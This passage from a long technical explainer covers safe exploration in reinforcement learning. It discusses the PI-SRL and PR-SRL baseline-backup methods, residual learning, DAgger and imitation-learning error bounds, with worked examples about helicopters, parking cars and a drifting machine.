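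The 5 per cent rule protects the copy from bad episodes. The parking baseline earns 4.75 per episode on average, so if that is also the best total so far, the learner uses only episodes that earn more than about 4.51. A collision ends the episode without the reward for parking, so no episode with a collision can qualify. The learner therefore learns nothing from a crash. It does not mark the place as dangerous and can make the same mistake again.

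García and Fernández acknowledge that learning only from positive δ is risk-seeking, because it gives extra weight to outcomes better than average. In a noisy task, a lucky disturbance can make a poor action look good. Small values of σ limit the damage, since each replacement differs only slightly from the action it replaces.

Anyone who reimplements the algorithm should also change the initial value of the best total reward. The published pseudocode sets it to 0, but helicopter episodes always have negative totals, so none would ever qualify. The initial value has to come from an episode the learner has completed.

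### How the car finds the shorter route

The parking task shows how these small changes accumulate. The baseline drives around the upper side of the obstacle, and after step one the memory contains a narrow band of cases along that route. Steering is a number between −1 and 1, and σ is 0.09.

In a hypothetical early episode with invented numbers, the stored action is to steer at 0.20, and the learner draws 0.27. The car turns a little more tightly than usual but stays within θ of a stored state. After a few more such turns it is closer to the obstacle than any stored state, so the baseline steers until the car is back within θ of one. The car reaches the garage slightly sooner and earns 4.9 instead of 4.75. The episode qualifies, so the tighter turns with a positive δ replace the old ones, and the states near the obstacle become known. In the next episode, the learner can start its variations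 from there.

García and Fernández show one learner's memory at four points. At the start, it contains the long upper route. After 50 episodes, the upper route is shorter but passes closer to the obstacle, which makes a collision more likely. After 100 episodes, the memory also contains an even shorter route that the learner has found along the lower side. By episode 200, only the lower route is left, because the algorithm has deleted the upper cases for lack of use.

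A series of small adjustments cannot move a route through an obstacle, so at some point the car must have passed below it for the first time. The memory had no cases there, so the baseline steered through that stretch. A baseline can therefore contribute actions to a route it would never take by itself, provided it acts sensibly in places it does not normally visit.

### Four simulated tasks

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and business management, all in simulation. In pole-balancing, the agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole upright, and it fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. In the business simulator, the agent sets ten variables, such as prices and advertising, in each of 52 rounds against five programmed competitors. It goes bankrupt if its losses exceed 10 per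 cent of net assets.

| Task | Numbers in a state / an action | Maximum cases (η) | Baseline's average result | Copy's average result | σ with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 3 / 1 | 207 | 4.75 | almost the same | 0.09 |
| Pole-balancing | 4 / 1 | 12,572 | 9,292 | 9,230 | 0.00009 |
| Helicopter | 12 / 4 | 49,735 | −78,036 | −85,130 | 0.009 |
| Business | 12 / 10 | 513 | €5.24 million | €4.02 million | 90 |

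García and Fernández averaged the main results over 10 runs and gave the two methods they compared with PI-SRL access to the same baseline. The evolutionary method from the helicopter competition included a network that copied the baseline in its first generation, and Geibel and Wysotzki's risk-sensitive learner started from the memory that PI-SRL had built in step one.

In the parking task, PI-SRL had no collisions at σ = 0.0009, but its reward stayed close to the baseline's. The simulated steering already has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about a hundred times larger, so at this setting the learner hardly tries anything new. At σ = 0.09, it earned the highest total reward, 3,053 over 500 episodes, or an average of 6.1 per episode compared with 4.75 for the baseline. It also crashed 78.8 times on average, or in about one episode in six. At σ = 0.9, when the steering is close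 to random, the car crashed far more often and earned less. The evolutionary method learned a policy similar to PI-SRL's best but had more collisions during learning.

The helicopter results were better. Over 5,000 episodes at the medium setting, σ = 0.0009, the helicopter never crashed and earned a total reward of −18.01 × 10⁷, or about −36,000 per episode. At σ = 0.009, it had some crashes but earned −7.57 × 10⁷, or about −15,100 per episode. The baseline earned −78,000 per episode, so the medium setting achieved about two-thirds of the improvement seen at σ = 0.009, although García and Fernández describe its performance as weak. The evolutionary method earned −7.13 × 10⁷, slightly more than PI-SRL at σ = 0.009, but crashed considerably more often. All of its crashes came early in learning, before PI-SRL's.

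In pole-balancing, failures became rarer as the policy improved. At the best setting, 126 of the 243 failures happened in the first 4,000 episodes and 117 in the next 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half. A better policy keeps the pole upright and the cart central, and therefore keeps both away from the limits. In parking, improving the policy is less favourable to safety because the shorter route passes closer to the obstacle. In the business simulator, the company never went bankrupt at σ = 9. It earned the most at σ = 90, with a few bankruptcies, and earned less at σ = 900, with more bankruptcies.

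The comparison with the risk-sensitive learner provides some evidence that backup actions help. That learner also started from the copied policy, but it had no baseline to fall back on. In the helicopter task, it crashed more and received less reward than PI-SRL did at its best setting, regardless of how the learner weighted risk against reward. The evidence isn't conclusive because the two methods also update their policies differently.

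### Starting from a worse policy

García and Fernández repeated step two of the helicopter task with memories that contained better or worse policies than the usual copy, using σ = 0.009 each time.

| Starting policy | Average reward per episode | Crashes before learning | Result of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | −13,940 | none | reward did not fall and may have risen slightly |
| Usual safe copy | −85,130 | none | near-optimal policy, few crashes |
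| Poor | −91,724 | occasional | near-optimal policy, more crashes |
| Very poor | −108,548 | in almost every episode | some improvement, but a worse final policy and many crashes |

The learner can therefore start from a policy that isn't perfectly safe, but it will have more accidents. The 5 per cent rule probably explains why the poor policy was good enough and the very poor one was not. A policy that crashes occasionally still produces many complete flights to learn from, unlike one that crashes almost every time. García and Fernández conclude that the learner that started from the very poor policy got stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though much better ones exist.

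### How much risk to take

With σ = 0, the learner repeats its stored actions exactly. It adds no risk of its own, but it can't improve much on the baseline, because every action in its memory came from the baseline. García and Fernández recommend starting with σ = 0.0000009 and raising it until the policy is good enough or there is too much damage, so a user may have to cause some accidents to find out that σ is too high. The best σ also differed by a factor of a million between pole-balancing and business, so a value from one task is little help in choosing one for another.

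Even turning off exploration (σ = 0) doesn't guarantee safety if the task changes. In one parking test, García and Fernández raised the steering noise from 0.1, its level when the learner copied the baseline, to 0.3. The car collided repeatedly with σ = 0, and with still more noise it collided in every episode. The noise pushed the car into unknown states, where the baseline's actions sometimes led to slightly better routes, so the reward rose a little despite the collisions. They do not report how often the baseline alone would have collided at this noise level, so the collisions may have been caused by the copy, the baseline or both.

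The method also relies on two smoothness assumptions: nearby states have similar optimal actions, and similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Without the first, the action of the nearest case could be wrong, and without the second, a small change to a safe action could be dangerous. The first assumption fails when a car is heading for the middle of an obstacle, because the car should steer left if it is slightly left of centre and right if it is slightly right. PI-SRL coped with the obstacle in the parking task, but García and Fernández warn that it would often explore into error states if these began right where the known states end. They suggest adding a way to detect known states that can lead directly to an error.

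### Handing over before it is too late

In PI-SRL, the baseline takes over only when the distance to the nearest case exceeds θ, and by then a falling helicopter may be beyond rescue. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this sudden switch with a gradual one. Policy reuse is a method in which a learner follows an older policy with some probability and its own new policy the rest of the time. In their version, the older policy is the baseline, and the probability of following it rises with the distance d to the nearest case:

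p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = k(d/θ − 1) + 1.

k determines how sudden the change is. With k = 6, the baseline acts less than 1 per cent of the time in a stored state, 12 per cent of the time halfway to the limit θ, and 73 per cent of the time at the limit. With k = 1, it acts half the time even in a stored state. The "+ 1" makes the baseline take over earlier. The formula in the paper has a minus sign instead of the plus, which would delay the handover and contradict the description and the results.

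The new algorithm, PR-SRL, also drops step one. It starts with an empty memory, so the baseline chooses every action at first and fewer as the memory fills. To test this change on its own, García and Fernández ran PI-SRL on the helicopter task with and without step one. The learner that started with an empty memory received less reward at first but caught up, and both versions crashed a similar number of times. So copying the baseline in advance is unnecessary if the baseline stays available during learning, because its backup actions fill the memory anyway.

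They then tested the gradual handover with σ = 0.009, the setting at which PI-SRL had crashed. With k = 6, the helicopter never crashed in 10 runs of 5,000 episodes and earned about as much reward as under PI-SRL. Lower values of k were also safe but earned less, while crashes returned at k = 12, where the handover is again almost a sudden switch. The business simulator showed the same pattern. At least in these two simulations, a gradual handover could avoid PI-SRL's accidents without giving up much of the improvement.

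The gradual handover in PR-SRL needs the baseline more often than PI-SRL does. Even under PI-SRL, the helicopter was in an unknown state for 667 of the 6,000 steps in an average episode, or about one in nine. A human teacher might have to answer every few seconds for hours, so García and Fernández used automatic controllers. The baseline still has to be safe. When they replaced it with policies that crashed occasionally or constantly, PR-SRL crashed too, although much less than PI-SRL with the same policies.

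### Learning corrections to a fixed baseline

Residual reinforcement learning uses the baseline at every step. The agent's action is the sum of two parts,

a = a_base + a_res,

where a_base comes from a fixed baseline policy and a_res is a correction that the agent learns. According to *Res-HIL* (2026), Johannink and colleagues used this method to improve a conventional controller for robotic assembly, and Silver and colleagues applied it to hand-designed controllers for other handling tasks. Alakuijala and colleagues later used a baseline that had learned from demonstrations by behavioural cloning. In a further method, Policy Decorator, the corrections cannot exceed a set size.

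For the drifting machine, where x′ = 1.2x + u + w and damage occurs beyond a drift of 1.5, such a limit can keep the learner safe and still leave it room to improve. Suppose the learner adds a correction r of size at most b to the safe baseline u = −x. The drift then follows x′ = 0.2x + r + w and in the worst case approaches (1 + b)/0.8, which stays within 1.5 if b is at most 0.2, whatever the learner does. A correction of 0.2 is also just enough to change the baseline, anywhere in the safe range, into u = −0.867x, the safe policy of this kind that uses the least control effort.

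If the baseline were u = −0.867x, which has no safety margin, no correction, however small, would be safe in every state. A more cautious baseline, u = −1.2x, allows corrections of up to 0.5. A baseline with a larger safety margin therefore lets the learner try larger corrections, even though it performs worse at the start.

In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real wheeled humanoid robot with two arms and five-fingered hands, whose actions each had 29 numbers. They trained a baseline by behavioural cloning and then froze it. A second, smaller network received the robot's observations and the baseline's proposed action, and learned a correction to that action. The only reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each update took half its data from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts.

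In one task, the robot had to pick up a small woolly ball and put it into a container. The baseline had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, but it succeeded only 14 per cent of the time with this ball. It usually failed because the hand hovered above the ball or missed it. After 134 attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot time, the success rate was 64 per cent. In the other task, the robot had to pass a package from one hand to the other and drop it into a container. The success rate rose from 23 to 64 per cent after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes of robot time. Ankile and colleagues ran the baseline and improved policies from the same starting positions, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running.

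The baseline was therefore far from optimal, but it usually failed harmlessly and could still guide the learning. In simulation, Ankile and colleagues also trained a learner on the same demonstrations with the same techniques, but without a baseline to correct. It did well on simpler tasks, but on harder two-armed tasks it learned more slowly or failed altogether. They call the baseline an "implicit safety constraint" because policies trained without one became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. Besides the baseline, the robot had force limits in its wrists and a check against hitting itself, and a person reset the scene after each attempt.

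A frozen baseline also limits what the robot can learn. Ankile and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't discover fundamentally different strategies. PI-SRL can move further from its baseline because each improved action becomes the starting point for the next variation. This is how the parking learner reached the other side of the obstacle, but it also means the method doesn't keep the learner within a fixed distance of the original safe actions.

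Some methods from 2026 let a person intervene during learning. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), the person intervenes as the robot learns corrections to a policy trained by behavioural cloning. In *Res-HIL*, a person supplies the backup action in states where the baseline fails, so the robot learns the right correction from the person instead of by trial and error.

### A separate policy for emergencies

Other recent systems use separate policies for the two jobs that García and Fernández gave to a single baseline. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy on demonstrations of the task and another on demonstrations of how to avoid or escape from situations close to failure. While the robot practises, the task policy keeps learning but the recovery policy stays fixed, because there is too little data on failures to improve it reliably.

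The switch between them depends on a world model, a learned simulation of what will happen next. Before each action, the model predicts the chance of failure at each of the next few steps and adds these up, with later steps counting for less. Suppose it predicts 0 now, 0.1 at the next step and 0.5 at the one after, with a discount of 0.9 per step. The total is 0 + 0.09 + 0.405 = 0.495. If the limit is 0.3, the total exceeds it and the recovery policy acts instead.

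The tasks on a real robot arm were to push fragile objects without hitting a wall, to push an object past a moving obstacle, and to play a form of football within boundaries. Li and colleagues report an average of 73.1 per cent fewer failures that required a person to intervene, such as breaking an object or knocking it out of reach. Performance was also 11.3 per cent better on average. Avoiding accidents can improve performance when an accident also ruins the attempt.

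This approach deals with a weakness of PI-SRL's distance measure, which treats every unfamiliar state as dangerous and every familiar one as safe. But it needs demonstrations of failures, which somebody has to cause on purpose or collect from earlier attempts. *SEVI* (2026) combines both ideas. A recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk of an action is high, or if the model has too little data about that action to make a reliable prediction. The second condition corresponds to the unknown state in PI-SRL. The recovery policy learns from recorded corrections rather than from practice on the robot, because practising a recovery means bringing the robot close to failure.

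The baseline can also be a controller that is guaranteed to reach the goal. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), the agent chooses at each step between a learned policy and such a fallback controller, which is meant to improve performance without losing the guarantee. PI-SRL has no comparable guarantee, and García and Fernández consider it completely safe only if the user stops after the algorithm's first step.

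## Why a baseline cannot give the right action in every state

PI-SRL gives control to the baseline whenever the learner is in an unknown state, so the baseline has to act well in states that may be new to it too. But García and Fernández write that the baseline "cannot demonstrate the correct action for every possible state". That phrase covers three different limits, which driving can illustrate.

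Sometimes no demonstration of the right action exists. A person who drives well for fifty hours stays in the lane, so the recordings contain no example of steering back from the grass verge, even though the driver knows how to do it.

Sometimes the baseline gives an action, but not the best one. For example, a cautious driver who slows to 20 km/h before every bend gets round them all but loses time at each.

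Sometimes the baseline's action is wrong because its designer did not anticipate the state. A cruise controller tuned on dry roads may brake late and hard behind a slower car. It issues the same command on ice, and the car slides into the one ahead.

Learning can fill in missing demonstrations if someone who knows the right action is there to provide it. It can improve mediocre actions by trial, because a faster way round the bend earns a higher reward. Wrong actions outside the controller's design range are harder to correct, because its output looks the same as usual. PI-SRL has no direct remedy for them, because it learns nothing from a crash and would use the baseline again in the same state.

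### Too many states to demonstrate

A learner could avoid unknown states if the baseline supplied an action for every state before learning began. García and Fernández give two reasons for not requiring this. The first is that there are too many states to demonstrate. Even if each of the helicopter's twelve state variables could take only ten values, there would be 10¹² combinations, and demonstrating one per second would take about 31,700 years.

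Their other reason is that many states are useless for learning the optimal policy. A helicopter that hovers well never spins at the edge of its permitted area, so a teacher's advice about that situation would be wasted. This argument is good for performance but weaker for safety, because an exploring learner leaves the optimal path and most needs advice in the states just off it. PI-SRL avoids the problem by getting advice only in the unknown states that the learner reaches.

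### The copy that stored 600,000 cases

Recording more of the baseline's behavior does not solve the problem, because the copy reaches different states from the baseline. García and Fernández first tried to copy their helicopter baseline by storing everything it did in 100 episodes of 6,000 steps, which gave 600,000 cases. That copy kept crashing, while the copy built by PI-SRL flew safely with at most a twelfth as many cases.

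They call this experiment informal and do not prove their explanation for the crashes. In a state that is not in memory, the copy takes the action of the nearest case, which differs a little from what the baseline would do. The difference moves the helicopter slightly away from the recorded flights, so the nearest case is then further away and its action fits less well. Eventually the helicopter is so far from any recorded state that the stored action is badly wrong.

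Storing everything did work in two other tasks. In parking, 50 episodes gave a copy about as good as the baseline. In the business simulator, 25 episodes gave a safe policy with an average profit of €3.98 million, almost the same as that of PI-SRL's copy. In pole-balancing, however, the copy usually let the pole fall or ran off the track. Both failures came in tasks where a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it. A tilting pole falls further under its own weight, but no similar force pushes a parking car away from its route.

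### How small errors compound

A short calculation shows how much a small error rate can cost. Suppose a copied driver makes T decisions, and in states that the demonstrator would visit, each decision is wrong with probability ε. Every step off the road costs 1, and every other step costs 0. In the worst case the copy has no idea how to get back, so a mistake at step t costs that step and all the remaining ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding this up over all steps gives an expected cost of at most

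ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T.

At ten decisions per second, a one-minute drive has T = 600. If ε is one in 10,000, the expected loss is about 18 steps. Only 6 per cent of drives contain a mistake, but those drives lose about 300 steps on average. If the car returned to the road after one bad step, the expected loss would be εT, or 0.06 steps. For a two-minute drive, the expected loss is 72 steps without this recovery and 0.12 with it.

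*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If each step's cost is at most 1, the copy's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². In some tasks this excess does grow that fast.

### Labelling the states that the copy reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects the demonstrator's advice in the states where the copy needs it. It works as follows:

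1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the program trains a copy on the recording.
2. The copy performs the task, and the demonstrator labels every state it reached with the action the demonstrator would have taken there.
3. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new copy.
4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, the program keeps the copy that performs best in validation.

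Let ε be the probability that the copy disagrees with the demonstrator in the states that the copy itself reaches. Let u be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the demonstrator makes every decision in an episode, and we then hand the decisions to the copy one at a time. Each handover adds at most εu to the expected loss, so all T handovers add at most uTε. If the demonstrator could always limit the loss from a wrong action to five steps, the car in the example would lose at most 5 × 600 × 0.0001 = 0.3 steps. The bound is εT only if a wrong action loses no more than one step.

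This helps only where the car can recover from mistakes. If one wrong turn sends it over a cliff, a label that arrives afterwards cannot help it recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is εT² again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human supplied the correct steering for images from the game. Training the plain copy on more of the human's laps did not improve it, because the laps were very similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, the plain copy often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never included Mario right next to an obstacle.

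DAgger supplies the missing demonstrations, but it identifies them by letting a half-trained copy of the baseline take control. The racing game used to test DAgger returns a fallen kart to the middle of the track, but a car that leaves a real road can't be reset this way. PI-SRL's first step collects similar data more cautiously, because the baseline takes control in unfamiliar states instead of labelling them afterwards.

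### What theory from 2024 and 2025 changed

Copying from recordings alone often scales better to long tasks than the T² bound suggests, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. A deterministic demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. The copy follows the same path as the demonstrator until they first disagree, so the probability p of at least one disagreement in an episode is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, the copy's expected reward is at most Rp below the demonstrator's.

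The remaining question is how much data it takes to make p small. Suppose the program has M candidate policies and picks the one that assigns the highest probability to the recorded actions, a criterion called log loss. With n recorded episodes, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

8R · ln(2M/δ)/n.

The bound depends on the length of the episode only through R. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 recordings, the bound is 14 per cent of R, and with 10,000 recordings it is 1.4 per cent. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². The older bound still holds for a given error rate per step, but the estimate of how many recordings it takes to keep whole episodes free of mistakes has changed.

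The result covers suboptimal baselines, provided the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates and the copy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all copies do in practice. If the copy uses separate parameters for each step, the number of recordings needed again grows with T², and questioning the demonstrator interactively can help. The number can also grow with T² if the demonstrator acts differently on different visits to the same state, as people often do.

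Continuous actions add a further difficulty. A copy can match the demonstrator exactly when it chooses among four buttons, but when it sets a steering angle it will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree, so it disagrees at the first step and p is close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast, both without control and under the demonstrator's control. Even in some of these systems, a smooth, deterministic copy's error in use exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

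The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Each demonstrator stabilises its own system but not the other, so a learned policy that closely imitates the recordings destabilises one of them. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate either demonstrator. In a simulation of such a system, zero control and random control both ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

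Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when a system may be unstable without control, as a helicopter is, any method that learns only from the demonstrator's recordings has exponential error in the worst case. This includes offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded actions and their rewards without trying any actions itself. Many tasks are easier than the worst case. When Foster and colleagues trained an imitator to copy a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, the imitator's loss as a share of the possible reward did not grow with the length of the episode.

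### When imperfect demonstrations help

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain behavioural cloning avoids this exponential growth in error if the demonstrator's recordings are sufficiently spread out over different states. A demonstrator that is sometimes pushed slightly off its path may therefore be a better teacher than one that never deviates from it.

In the drifting machine example, x′ = 1.2x + u + w and damage occurs when the drift exceeds 1.5. In still air, the safe baseline u = −x keeps the machine at x = 0, so every recorded action is 0. A copy that always outputs 0 matches the recording perfectly. But if the machine starts 0.01 away from x = 0 under this copy, the drift grows 20 per cent per step and passes 1.5 after 28 steps.

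Suppose someone disturbs the controls while the baseline is running and records the action the baseline intended. The machine moves out of position and the baseline corrects it, so the recording includes pairs such as x = 0.3 and u = −0.3. If the copy assumes that u is proportional to x, one such pair is enough to find the right gain. But the disturbance must stay small. In full wind, the baseline can keep the drift within 1.5 only if the disturbance is at most 0.2.

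Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that adding noise during some of the demonstrations prevents the copied policy's errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable without control. The main condition is that the effects of a disturbance die away while the demonstrator is in control. The noise pushes the system in the same directions as the copy's errors would, so the recordings show how to correct them. They conclude that these systems don't require querying the demonstrator repeatedly, as DAgger does. On a simulated running robot, adding noise worked about as well as repeated querying. On a simulated humanoid, methods that query repeatedly could do worse than adding noise, partly because the early copies performed poorly and led to unhelpful states.

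Zhang and colleagues analysed a remedy for systems that are stable without control, and it needs no extra data. The copy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between, so its errors have fewer chances to affect its next decision. This suits a robot arm that receives target positions, because a lower-level controller keeps the arm steady, but it would not suit the drifting machine, whose drift grows between checks.

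When somebody disturbs a demonstrator's controls from outside, the recording still contains the right response at every step. But when a driver swerves by mistake and recovers, behavioural cloning copies both the swerve and the recovery. The copy can still be safer than a copy of a flawless driver if it recovers often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy of the flawless driver leaves the road in 1 per cent of drives and never gets back. A copy of a sloppy driver leaves it in 10 per cent of drives but gets back 95 per cent of the time, so it crashes in only 0.5 per cent of drives. If it got back only 80 per cent of the time, it would crash in 2 per cent.

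Offline reinforcement learning could improve on both copies, because the rewards distinguish the swerves from the recoveries. If it removed nine-tenths of the swerves and kept the recoveries, the sloppy driver's data would produce a policy that crashes in 0.05 per cent of drives. Such an improvement requires recordings of successful recoveries from the states the learner will reach, and rewards that show which actions were mistakes. Without both, imperfect data may just be worse, as the mixed recordings were in Guo and colleagues' cloning experiments.

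### Recognising an unfamiliar state

Any set of recordings will miss some states, so the learner has to detect when it reaches one. PI-SRL treats a state as missing if no stored state lies within a distance θ, which must not be too large.

For the drifting machine, we can calculate how large θ may be. Suppose the memory contains the baseline's action u = −x at evenly spaced points, and the learner uses the action from the nearest point. If that point is up to θ away, the action is wrong by up to θ. In the worst case, the drift then approaches (1 + θ)/0.8, which is within 1.5 only if θ is at most 0.2.

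With θ = 0.5, stored actions at −1, 0 and 1 are enough to make every state up to the point of damage count as known. Four full-strength gusts in the same direction then take the drift to 1, 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, and the machine is damaged without the learner ever calling on the baseline. A more forceful baseline tolerates larger errors, so with u = −1.2x, θ could be as large as 0.42.

Too small a threshold θ is safe but requires many stored points. Covering the range from −1.5 to 1.5 takes 8 points with θ = 0.2 and 75 with θ = 0.02. With twelve such variables and a separate threshold for each, the numbers are about 7 × 10¹⁰ and 3 × 10²². Because PI-SRL's memory is limited, a very small θ would also make the learner use the baseline again in previously known states.

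Distance can also be the wrong measure. Euclidean distance gives differences of one metre and one metre per second the same weight, and García and Fernández acknowledge that it does not suit many problems. More seriously, the distance depends only on the variables in the state. If a car's state consists of its position and speed, the distance between an icy bend and the same bend in summer is zero at the same speed. The learner treats the icy bend as known and brakes as it would on a dry road. It could detect the ice only by its effects, for example if braking slowed the car less than in the recordings.

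### Asking for help

When a learner recognises that it does not know what to do, it can ask a person or a controller that does. García and Fernández describe work by Chernova and Veloso from 2007 and 2008 in which the learner requests another demonstration when a state is very different from those already demonstrated, or when it cannot choose a single action with certainty. The second test can catch problems that the first misses, such as a fork in a familiar road where some recorded drivers turn left and others turn right.

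How often the learner has to ask depends on how far one answer can be reused. Suppose the drifting machine's learner asks only when it has not already asked at a state within 0.2 of its current one. The states where it asks are then more than 0.2 apart, so it asks at most 15 questions between −1.5 and 1.5, however long the machine runs. The reused answers are accurate enough to keep it safe because 0.2 is the largest safe threshold. With twelve variables, the number of possible questions becomes enormous, but a learner that stays close to the baseline's usual path will reach only a small fraction of the possible states.

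This works because similar drifts need similar corrections. But in camera images, a red traffic light and a green one may differ by only a few pixels and require opposite actions. If a learner measures distance in pixels, it can infer little about one junction from an answer about another. It must query at nearly every junction, or it will eventually drive through a red light.

Asking the mentor can fill gaps in the recordings, but only if the mentor also knows the answer and can give it in time. A mentor who has never driven on ice can only guess what to do on an icy bend, and advice that takes two seconds comes too late to help a driver who is already skidding.

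### Backups that work everywhere and backups that work in a region

In some states no right action exists. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 56 metres to stop. If a wall blocks the whole road 40 metres ahead, the car will hit it whatever action it takes. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, call such situations "lead-to-fatal" states. An agent may have a sensor that warns of nearby danger, but the agent cannot directly perceive that a collision has become inevitable.

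Safe exploration methods differ in how much of the state space the backup policy must cover. According to Mannucci and colleagues, a 2008 method by Hans and co-authors assumes a fixed backup policy that works everywhere the system may go and a safety function that permits or forbids each action. This protects the system strongly, but someone has to supply both the policy and the function before learning begins.

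Mannucci and colleagues group García and Fernández's method with those that need a controller guaranteed to be safe. This overstates the requirement in Definition 7, which is only that the baseline's advice in unknown states makes error states less likely.

In earlier work, Mannucci and colleagues used a more modest backup, a short sequence of actions that brings the agent close to a state it has already visited. The agent searches for such a sequence at every step and rejects any action for which it finds none, so it doesn't need a safe policy in advance. The 2016 version replaces the search with a safety score for each action to reduce computation. It still needs a model of the dynamics with known limits on its error, and a warning of nearby danger. Because the model's errors accumulate, predictions become less precise the further ahead they reach, which favours backups that quickly return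 the agent close to a state it has visited.

Many systems have only a regional backup. Suppose the drifting machine's motor can push with a force of at most 1.25. If the drift starts within 1.25, the baseline u = −x keeps it there in any wind. At a drift of 1.4 the machine is still undamaged, but even with the motor at full force, three strong gusts take the drift to 1.43, 1.47 and 1.51. No policy can guarantee safety from there. The switch therefore has to keep the drift within 1.25, where the backup is reliable, because waiting until damage begins at 1.5 would be too late. It can accept a learner's action only if that action leaves the drift between −0.25 and 0.25 before the next gust.

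## Why the baseline must still be safer than random exploration

Outside the region where a backup is reliable, the baseline's action may be wrong, but García and Fernández still require it to be safer than a random action. A learner without advice would explore randomly in an unknown state, so it would be better off without a baseline that is more dangerous than random exploration.

A learner could also take the action stored for the nearest known state, however far away that is. Suppose the drifting machine (x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with damage beyond 1.5) is at a drift of 1.4, and the nearest stored state is x = 1 with the action −1. If all gusts between −1 and 1 are equally likely, this action causes damage at the next step 9 per cent of the time. A random action between −1.5 and 1.5 causes damage 56 per cent of the time, and the safe baseline's action of −1.4 never does. A worse baseline with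 a 30 per cent risk would still be safer than random exploration, but here the learner should ignore it and use the stored action. Stored actions are not dependable everywhere, though. The helicopter copy, for example, crashed despite having 600,000 cases.

An agent that explores randomly also discovers danger only through accidents. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) that the agent must break a limit often enough for the penalty to influence its earlier decisions. Under common update rules, a first fall from a cliff lowers only the value of the last state before the edge. The values of earlier states drop only after the agent passes through them again.

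### How small risks add up

Suppose that 1 per cent of a helicopter's actions are random, and that one random action in 1,000 is fatal. The risk at each step is then 1 in 100,000, and the probability of a crash in an episode of 6,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^6000 ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 per cent.

That is about 290 crashes in 5,000 episodes, the length of García and Fernández's helicopter experiment. For a 95 per cent chance of completing every episode without a crash, no more than about one random action in 5.8 million could be fatal.

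The calculation assumes that all random actions are equally dangerous, but a random twitch of the controls is more likely to crash a helicopter that is already tilting than one that is level. Random actions are more likely to be dangerous in unknown states, because the learner reaches those states by leaving its usual path.

A baseline may have to act far more often than the 60 times per episode in this example. Suppose the helicopter spends a ninth of each episode, or 667 steps, in unknown states. If the learner acted at random on all of those steps, with the same risk of 1 in 1,000, it would crash in 49 per cent of episodes. A baseline whose actions were ten times safer would still crash in 6.5 per cent of episodes, or about 320 in 5,000.

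### What "safer" has to mean

García and Fernández do not define "safer" in this condition, but PI-SRL's rule that the baseline keeps control until the agent is back in a known state suggests a definition. Let h^π(s) be the probability that an agent that starts in s and follows the policy π enters an error state before it reaches a known state. The baseline is safer than random exploration if

h^baseline(s) < h^random(s)

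for every state s in which the learner hands over control. The baseline's risk in other states doesn't matter, because it never starts to act there. What happens after the return to a known state doesn't count either, because the learner is then choosing the actions again.

The definition compares whole takeovers because the risk of a single action can be misleading. Suppose a robot has to get off a crumbling ledge. A cautious policy needs 1,000 actions to crawl off, each with a 0.1 per cent risk of falling. A faster policy needs ten actions, each with a 1 per cent risk. Each action of the cautious policy is ten times safer, but the robot falls 63 per cent of the time under that policy, compared with 10 per cent under the faster one.

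*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a related reason for calling policies, rather than states or actions, safe or unsafe. A safe policy and an unsafe one can take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do next or how often they return to that state.

### How often the baseline can be wrong

Suppose an agent stands two steps from a cliff and two steps from safe ground. At each move it takes one step towards the safe ground with probability p, and otherwise one step towards the cliff. After two moves it has reached safety with probability p², fallen with probability (1 − p)², or returned to where it started with probability 2p(1 − p). The probability F of eventually falling therefore satisfies

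F = (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)F, which gives F = (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

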